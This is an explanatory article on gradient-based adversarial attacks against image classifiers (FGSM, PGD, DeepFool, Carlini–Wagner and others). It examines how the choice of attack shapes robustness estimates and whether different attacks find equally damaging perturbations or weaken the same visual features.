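# How the choice of attack affects what is concluded about adversarial perturbations, and whether different attacks converge

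## How gradient-based attacks find adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, found by an algorithm, that causes the model to make a mistake. In the best-known cases, a neural network mislabels a photograph it had labeled correctly, after changes too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since written many algorithms, called attacks, that produce such changes. Researchers also use attacks to estimate how robust a model is, by counting the images it still labels correctly when attacked, so the estimate depends on the attack as well as the model.

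### Classifiers, losses and budgets

An image classifier takes an image $x$, represented as $d$ pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the model classifies an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

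An attack keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the image, usually to raise the loss that the weights were trained to lower. Most attacks choose the change using the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one forward and one backward pass through the network, so finding which way to change every pixel takes little computation.

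The perturbation $\delta$ is the change added to the input $x$, so the model receives $x + \delta$. A norm measures how big $\delta$ is. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed values, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. If an attack shifts 100 pixel values by 0.1 each, the perturbation has size 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Shifting one value by 1 gives the same ℓ2 size, but a size of 1 in both ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that no such measure matches human perception perfectly and declined to say which is best.

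The budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation size an attacker may use. The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. A common capability limit for small colour images is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to about 3% of its range.

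### Two optimisation problems

Most attacks try to solve one of two problems. The first fixes the budget and looks for the most damage:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The second asks for an error and looks for the smallest change that causes one:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \ne y, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

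*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sorts attacks into these two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. Researchers usually summarise a fixed-budget attack by robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at the chosen budget $\varepsilon$. For a minimum-norm attack, they tend to report the mean or median size of the perturbations. A single run of a minimum-norm attack also gives robust accuracy at every budget, because a perturbation of size 0.02 counts as a success at any budget of 0.02 or more. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget.

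The attacker wants to change the label, but a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. In the first problem, the attack instead increases the loss, a smooth quantity that tends to be higher when the model makes errors. Because the loss of a deep network is a bumpy function of its input, neither problem has a practical exact solution in general, and the attacks below approximate the solution in different ways.

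### One step, many steps, random starts

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, basing it on an argument about linear models. If a model computes the score $w \cdot x$, adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, each entry of $\delta$ can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$, so the score increases most when every entry has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude $m$, the increase is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same. For example, a 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the score would increase by about 10.5.

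For a neural network, FGSM pretends that the loss is linear around the image and applies the same rule to the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one step and stops, whether or not the label has changed, and its only setting is $\varepsilon$. The method is exact on logistic regression, which is a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On deep networks the method is only a rough approximation, though often good enough. With the same $\varepsilon$, it made a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassify 89.4% of the digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals.

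The guess gets worse as the step gets longer, because the gradient at the original image says less and less about the loss further away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore cut the step into small pieces and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{ x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\big) \big\},$$

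where Clip pushes any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value. BIM needs a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps as well as $\varepsilon$. On the 0–255 pixel scale, Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\, 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which makes twenty steps for a budget of 16. They chose the rule by rule of thumb, to let the image reach the edge of the allowed region at a bearable cost. In a targeted version, the attack instead raises the probability of the class that the model considers least likely, so that a dog becomes an aeroplane and not just another breed of dog.

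Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form made standard by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), takes the same steps as BIM but starts from a random point inside the allowed region. The two attacks are otherwise so similar that the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as ℓ∞ PGD with the random start switched off, and Carlini and colleagues warn that running both adds little. Because the start is random, a second run can end somewhere else, so a researcher can restart the attack and keep the best result. Each run stops after a preset number of steps. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale and trained against 7 steps of 2.

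"Projected" refers to the general form of the clipping step, which returns the image to the nearest point of the allowed region whatever the norm. Each gradient step follows the sign of the gradient under ℓ∞, and the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, under ℓ2.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, took on the minimum-norm problem, in ℓ2. They too began with a linear model. Let a two-class model decide by the sign of $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The decision boundary is then a flat surface, and the shortest way across it is the perpendicular:

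$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 10$, this gives $r = (-1.2, -1.6)$, which has length 2 and brings $f$ exactly to zero.

A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. When there are more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class $k$ and moves towards the nearest. The estimate is the gap between the rival's score and the original class's score, divided by the length of the difference between the gradients of the two scores. Because the result tends to land on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push it across. DeepFool has no budget or step size to choose, and in their tests it usually needed fewer than three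 iterations. It is untargeted, and it can be adapted to other norms by modifying the step. It is also greedy, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool found much smaller perturbations than FGSM. On GoogLeNet, a network for the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average DeepFool perturbation had 0.0019 times the ℓ2 length of the image, compared with 0.047 for FGSM when scaled to fool the network on 90% of images. Part of such gaps comes from measuring in ℓ2, because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. On a small MNIST network, FGSM's perturbations were 5 times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2, but only 2.6 times as large in ℓ∞ when DeepFool used its ℓ∞ step.

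### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack of Carlini and Wagner also looks for the smallest perturbation, at far greater expense. In its main, ℓ2 form it is targeted, and it folds the demand for an error into the quantity that it minimises:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'), \; -\kappa \Big).$$

Here $t$ is the target class. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is positive while some other class outranks $t$ and zero once $t$ ranks first. After that, only the size term affects the search, and it moves the image back towards the original, so the search settles near the decision boundary. A positive $\kappa$ requires the target to lead by that margin, which produces more confident errors but larger perturbations.

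To keep pixels valid without clipping, Carlini and Wagner write each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise the $w_i$ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They use a modified binary search to find the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but gave larger perturbations. They also start from several random points near the image, because a single descent can get stuck. When they compared candidate formulas for $f$, they ran 20 rounds of the search with 10,000 Adam steps in each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target, compared with a single step for FGSM.

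In that comparison of seven formulas, the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from cross-entropy, which did worst and had been the usual choice until then. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, also note that in a targeted attack the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero once the model is confident in the target class. This leaves the attack with little gradient to work with, a problem that using the logits avoids because they do not level off.

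Carlini and Wagner also built versions for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until only a small set can still change. For an untargeted result, one can run the attack against every wrong class and keep the successful example closest to the original input.

### Search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. It changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change only if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It needs the model's output scores but no gradients, and it stops when the model misclassifies the input or when it runs out of queries.

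| Attack | What it optimises | Norm | When it stops | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Linearised loss within a budget | ℓ∞ | After one step | $\varepsilon$ |
| BIM | Loss within a budget | ℓ∞ | After a preset number of steps | $\varepsilon$, step size, steps |
| PGD | Loss within a budget, from a random start | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | After a preset number of steps | $\varepsilon$, step size, steps, restarts |
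| DeepFool | Perturbation size | ℓ2, adaptable | When the label changes | Overshoot (0.02) |
| Carlini–Wagner | Size plus a weighted logit gap | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions | When the search for $c$ ends | Target, $\kappa$, range of $c$, steps, starts |
| Square | Score gap within a budget | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | At the first error or the query limit | $\varepsilon$, query limit, first square size |

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

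A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly and for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. A successful attack on an image proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Similarly, the smallest perturbation that a minimum-norm attack finds may be larger than the smallest that exists. Mathematical proofs that no harmful perturbation exists would give a lower bound on robustness. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that checking every point of an ℓ∞ region is in general computationally intractable, so evaluators use attacks and try to make them strong.

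An attack's failure to find harmful inputs can be weak evidence that a model is safe. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) formalizes this for attacks that sample at random. If harmful inputs fill a fraction $q$ of the region and the attack draws $N$ independent, uniformly random points, it misses all of them with probability $(1-q)^N$. When $q$ is one in a million and $N$ is 10,000, a vulnerable model has a 99% chance of being declared safe.

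Gradient attacks search far more cleverly than this, but they have their own ways to fail. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is so confident that the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, every term of the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the AutoAttack ensemble, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all entries of the defence's gradient were zero, and PGD achieved little. When Croce and Hein divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where the gradients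 are useless to the attack but the harmful perturbations still exist.

Even without masking, the gaps between attacks can be wide. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (one trained on perturbed images) at a single perturbation budget and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), the bounds from PGD and a rival attack on one MNIST classifier differed by more than 22%. Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a check for this, which is to modify the defended model so that a harmful perturbation certainly exists and then rerun the original attack. If the attack fails there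 too, its failure on the real model is poor evidence of robustness.

Running several attacks tightens the bound, provided that the evaluator combines them image by image. Take ten images that a model classifies correctly, and two attacks with the same budget (× marks an image that the attack breaks):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
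| Attack A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| Attack B | | | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 50% |
| A and B together | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 30% |

Attack A breaks four of the ten images, attack B breaks five, and together they break seven. An evaluator who reports only the stronger attack would put robust accuracy at 50%, but the combined results show that it is at most 30%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting per image across attacks for this reason. The true figure could be lower still, since another attack might break images 8 to 10. If B had broken images 1 to 5, A would have added nothing, because B would have already broken every image that A did.

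The table doesn't show whether A and B did the same thing to images 3 and 4. They may have pushed both images towards the same wrong class by changing the same parts of the picture, or they may have found unrelated weaknesses. Whether different attacks find the same perturbations depends on whether "the same" means equal damage, the same altered features, or the same pattern of pixel changes. Some differences come from the design of the attacks, since PGD tends to use its whole perturbation budget while DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary.

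The second question is whether a conclusion reached with one attack holds with another. In an early example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The training seemed to have a larger effect when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool, and FGSM missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra pass through the data.

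## The view that strong attacks reach equally damaging perturbations

On one view, strong gradient-based attacks all do about the same damage, raising the loss by similar amounts. Mądry and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in 2017. They wanted to train networks that would resist attacks nobody had invented yet, which required an attack that comes close to the worst case.

### Training against the worst perturbation

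Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images and their correct labels. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep the loss small even for the worst perturbation within the budget. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But the trainer knows only the highest loss that the attack found, which may be lower than the true maximum.

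FGSM was too weak for the inner problem when the budget was large. Networks trained on its perturbations overfitted to them and remained vulnerable to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, and in those cases FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss at an inner maximum gives a direction in which to improve the weights. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

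### 100,000 restarts

To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, they restarted it from many random points around the same image, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off at a similar height in each run. For five example images, they ran 100,000 restarts, each continuing until its loss stopped rising. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers.

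Pixel by pixel, the perturbations from two PGD runs on the same image had about as little in common as two random perturbations. They were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, and the angle between them was close to 90°. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random patterns of plus and minus signs of that length typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

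Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two maxima. The loss was highest at the ends and lower in the middle, but everywhere on the line it was well above the loss at a random point. The runs had therefore reached separate peaks of similar height.

A made-up two-pixel image can show the same pattern. Suppose the loss is $\max(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ and the ℓ2 budget is 1. One run may end at $(1, 0)$ and another at $(0, 1)$. Both reach the highest possible loss, 1, but they change different pixels and their cosine similarity is 0. Halfway between them, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the loss is 0.5, which is still above the unchanged image's loss of 0.

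Mądry and colleagues found that different restarts of PGD reach similar losses with different perturbations. That similarity is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model can be fooled, but it doesn't justify treating a single PGD perturbation as a guide to what the model is sensitive to, since another restart would have produced a different one.

Mądry and colleagues also thought the spread of maxima showed that the subspace account of adversarial examples was incomplete. In that account, harmful perturbations fill a limited set of directions around an image. Some perturbations in their experiments even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew.

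Attacks that don't use gradients also find different perturbations from run to run. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) ran a random search on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, changing one pixel value at a time and keeping each change unless it made the objective worse. Different random seeds gave different successful perturbations, which the paper takes as evidence of many local optima. That is probably right, although a random search that stopped before reaching a local optimum would also give a different perturbation each time.

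There is some theory on why the losses should agree. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied a two-layer network with random weights, as at the start of training, under an ℓ2 budget. They proved that PGD gets close to a local maximum in a manageable number of steps. They also showed that when the budget is small enough, the edge of the allowed region has only one maximum, so every run should end at nearly the same perturbation. They offer the closeness of the maxima as a partial explanation of the concentrated losses, but this seems a poor fit because the maxima that Mądry and colleagues found were far apart. The theory also may not carry over to trained networks, because in Deng and colleagues' experiments PGD had much more trouble escaping low-loss regions after many rounds of adversarial training.

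### From agreeing restarts to a "universal" attack

Mądry and colleagues went beyond what their histograms showed and conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" adversary among such first-order methods. If they were right, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They admitted that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them. They compared this to modern cryptography, which aims to be safe against attackers with limited computing time rather than every conceivable attacker.

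As further evidence, they attacked their adversarially trained networks in several ways. These were the robust accuracies in 2017, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 20 restarts | 89.3% (100 steps) | not reported |
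| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

No attack in the table beats the best PGD run, but the last row is PGD with a different loss rather than the full Carlini–Wagner attack, so the table mostly compares versions of one search method. On MNIST, extra steps and restarts changed the result more than the choice of loss did.

The finding that restarts mattered is compatible with them all reaching similar losses, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label. If only two classes are in contention, the model misclassifies the input once its cross-entropy loss passes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Runs that end at losses of 0.65 and 0.75 look alike in a histogram, but only the second causes a misclassification.

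Similar losses can also be misleading across models, although the evidence for this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) is limited. Durgule trained two small networks on images of clothing and found similar average loss curves under PGD, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule recorded these curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%). The large gap in robust accuracy (8.35% and 68.24%) appeared only at a budget of 0.2.

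The conjecture's bigger weakness is that it generalizes from restarts of one algorithm to all gradient methods. The restarts share a loss function and a way of choosing steps, so they can all miss the same damaging perturbations. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) relays the suggestion that this happens because random starting points may produce nearly identical model outputs, which leads many restarts to similar results.

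Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, built a simple example in which the input is a single number and a linear model chooses among three classes. The first wrong class never gets the highest score within the allowed range, but the second does at the left end. An untargeted attack raises the score of whichever wrong class is ahead. If it starts in the right half, it raises the first wrong class's score by moving to the right end, and fails. Two random restarts succeed 75% of the time in this version, but only 25% of the time in another where fewer starting points lead left.

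In the second version, most runs would produce similar but wrong results. Even 100,000 restarts can't rule this out, because they can all miss a rare starting point, just as random sampling can miss rare harmful inputs.

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD against each wrong class separately. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it cut robust accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD with 180 restarts and the same amount of computation. On the MNIST network, PGD with 1,800 restarts was the stronger attack, cutting robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the CIFAR-10 network being almost linear near its data, a condition under which MultiTargeted provably does well. The MNIST network, they argue, is much more irregular, so attacking it takes more starting points.

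Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) challenged this view more directly in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, repeating the 100,000-restart experiment on two MNIST images. As before, PGD's losses were concentrated, this time between 0 and 1, and no run fooled the model. Their interval attack fooled it from more than 50,000 of the same starting points. This attack computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over a small region, follows the slope of those bounds to a promising area, and then runs PGD from there.

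Wang and colleagues picked the two images from those that PGD had failed on and the interval attack had succeeded on, so they were not typical. The interval attack also arguably falls outside the conjecture. Wang and colleagues call it first-order, but it passes whole ranges of inputs through the network's layers, which takes more than the gradient of the loss at a point. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it brought accuracy down to 88.42%, but Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD later brought it slightly lower. Still, the two images show that tightly clustered losses don't prove that PGD has found the worst case.

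Exact solvers can test this view on small networks, and their results support it, although PGD sometimes misses a harmful perturbation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), a network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly after PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts, but an exact solver found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a 2. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with an exact solver on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that PGD was far more likely to miss when the smallest harmful perturbation was close to the maximum allowed size. This is what one would expect if PGD usually gets near the maximum possible damage without quite reaching it.

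### A more varied search

The clearest counterexample to the conjecture uses nothing except input gradients. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, introduced the Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG). They compared it with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD by Croce and Hein that adds momentum and halves its step size when progress stalls. ACG keeps APGD's rule for step sizes but chooses its direction differently:

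$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k\, s_{k-1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{ x_k + \eta_k \cdot \operatorname{sign}(s_k) \big\}.$$

Here $g_k$ is the current gradient, $s_{k-1}$ is the previous direction and $\eta_k$ is the step size. The weight $\beta_k$ depends on how much the gradient has changed since the previous step. As a result, ACG moves further between steps and covers more of the allowed region.

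Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and APGD on 64 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, with five restarts of 100 steps each. ACG succeeded more often on 63 of them. The gain in success rate was under one percentage point on 57 of the 63, and the largest was 6.10 points, from 49.67% to 55.77%. On about three quarters of the models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD.

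ACG also switched from one wrong class to another more often during its search. On CIFAR-10, the leading wrong class changed at least once for 42.47% of images with ACG, compared with 1.36% with APGD. Where both attacks succeeded, they ended with different leading wrong classes on only about 6% of images. Where only ACG succeeded, they did so on 96%.

Yamamura and colleagues measured how varied a search is with a Diversity Index, which is higher when the search's last ten points are scattered than when they cluster. ACG scored higher than APGD, especially early in the search. They then tested whether this early variety mattered, using the model with the 6.10-point gap. Runs that began with conjugate-gradient steps and later switched to ordinary gradient steps succeeded about 55.8% of the time, as often as ACG. Runs that switched the other way succeeded at most 50.85% of the time.

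How strongly this counts against the conjecture depends on what "significantly better" means. The typical gain on these models, half a point, is arguably compatible with it, but a gain of six points is not. APGD's own restarts gave no sign of that larger gain, since going from one restart to five had added less than a point on that model.

Later work has narrowed the gaps but not closed them. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, modified ACG to take longer steps and tested the result, ReACG, on 30 models. Robust accuracy was roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points lower under ReACG than under APGD, and 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than under ACG. APGD still did better on some models that combine two networks, though even there ReACG succeeded on images where APGD failed. With 400 or more steps, the original ACG also did better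 than ReACG on the CIFAR datasets.

On ImageNet, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy given by RobustBench's ensemble of attacks, and that APGD often does no better. The paper also found that when PGD fails to break an image, it often returns to exactly the same point and then repeats the same steps forever, usually at the edge of the allowed region. Some of the levelled-off losses that Mądry and colleagues saw may therefore have come from runs that were repeating steps rather than runs that had reached a maximum.

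## The view that different attacks change the same features

Two perturbations can have little in common pixel by pixel and still affect the same part of a picture. Two attacks on a photograph of a shark, for example, might change different sets of pixels but both make the fin harder to recognize. On this view, attacks converge because models trained on similar data rely on many of the same features. To change the label, an attack has to weaken those features or add the features of another class, and the choice of algorithm mostly affects the noise around them.

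Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this view most directly, in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They reasoned that people label images by features they can recognize, such as a car's tyre or a rooster's crest. A model that has learned to reproduce those labels should depend at least partly on such features, so a perturbation that fools it should alter them. A rival idea is that perturbations alter patterns that help a model classify but mean nothing to people.

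Most perturbations look like static to people. Menn and colleagues suggested that this is because a network's gradient is noisy and because each network has learned only some of the useful features, so a perturbation made for it alters only those. If the noise differs between networks, averaging the perturbations for many networks should cancel the noise and combine the features from each network into something visible.

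### Averaging over 270 models

They took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, including great white sharks, tree frogs, ambulances and pizzas. For each photograph $x$ and each attack, they computed

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}\big),$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation that the attack finds for model $i$ and $N_{ij}$ is a small amount of random noise. With $m = 270$ models and $n = 10$ noisy copies of the photograph per model, each result is an average of 2,700 perturbations. The noisy copies are a way to get more perturbations out of a limited supply of networks, which an earlier preprint on the same idea, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), had named as a limitation.

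The main attacks were BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. For comparison, Menn and colleagues also ran each attack on a single network, ResNet-50, and averaged over the 270 models without adding noise. They left the perturbed images unclipped, because clipping can create a resemblance between a perturbation and its image. If a pixel is already at its brightest, a clipped attack can only darken it, so the perturbation looks like a negative of the image whatever the model has learned.

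The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks showed the object as a negative of itself. The shark's outline, for example, was visible with its light and dark areas reversed. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding such a perturbation lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. In a linear model with score $w \cdot x$, subtracting a tenth of the object's pattern would remove a tenth of what the object contributes to the score.

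Targeted attacks tended to produce a "generation effect", in which the perturbation adds features of the target class. When the Carlini–Wagner attack was used to change an image's classification from Siamese cat to tiger, the averaged perturbation made the fur more orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. When the change was from hen to rooster, the crest became larger and redder.

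The generation effect was subtler, and they looked for it between similar classes. There are many ways to make a car look like a snake, so perturbations from different models add different features, which cancel when averaged. This limits the view, since targeted attacks between unlike classes may have no common features to converge on.

### Whether the visible features do the damage

Menn and colleagues tested whether people could recognize the shapes by showing them the averaged BIM perturbations, inverted and rescaled for display, and asking them to pick the class from the list of 20. Twelve people labelled each group of 50 perturbations. With the best and worst scores in each group excluded, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

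They didn't have the resources to repeat this for every attack, so they used the network VGG-16 in place of the human judges. They also tested how much the perturbations reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 and three other networks. On average, the four networks correctly classified 81.8% of the unchanged photographs. For this test, they kept only the sign of each pixel's change and set its size to 0.02, so that all the perturbations were equally large.

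| | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 names the class from a single-model perturbation | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VGG-16 names the class from an averaged perturbation | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Average accuracy of the three networks other than ResNet-50 after a single-model perturbation | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Average accuracy of the same three networks after an averaged perturbation | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

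Random changes of the same size left accuracy at 82.0%. The single-model perturbations mainly affected ResNet-50, the network they were made for, cutting its accuracy to 7% or less. The averaged ones reduced accuracy about equally on all four networks.

A recognizable shape in a perturbation might be a by-product that contributes little to the error. To test this, Menn and colleagues used pixel-level annotations to separate the parts of each averaged perturbation inside and outside the object's outline. The inside part alone reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the outside part alone reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, despite covering a somewhat larger area.

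A repeat of the test used averages made without noisy copies and raised the size of the changes to 0.1. The inside part brought accuracy down to 11.3%, while accuracy with the outside part levelled off at 61% or higher. The changes inside the outline therefore caused most of the drop in accuracy. The background also contributed, because at size 0.02 the whole perturbation lowered accuracy clearly more than the inside part alone.

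### How similar the three attacks were

If the attacks weaken the same features, their perturbations for the same image should become more alike as averaging removes the noise. Menn and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, comparing BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations and averaging over the 200 photographs:

| Perturbations compared | Cosine similarity between attacks |
|---|---|
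| Made for one model | 0.13–0.31 |
| Averaged over models | 0.40–0.58 |
| Averaged over models and noisy copies | 0.43–0.64 |

The rise from the first row to the second is good evidence that the three attacks share a component, but how much similarity the figures represent depends on what chance alone would produce. The noisy copies added little, so they are unlikely to have caused the rise.

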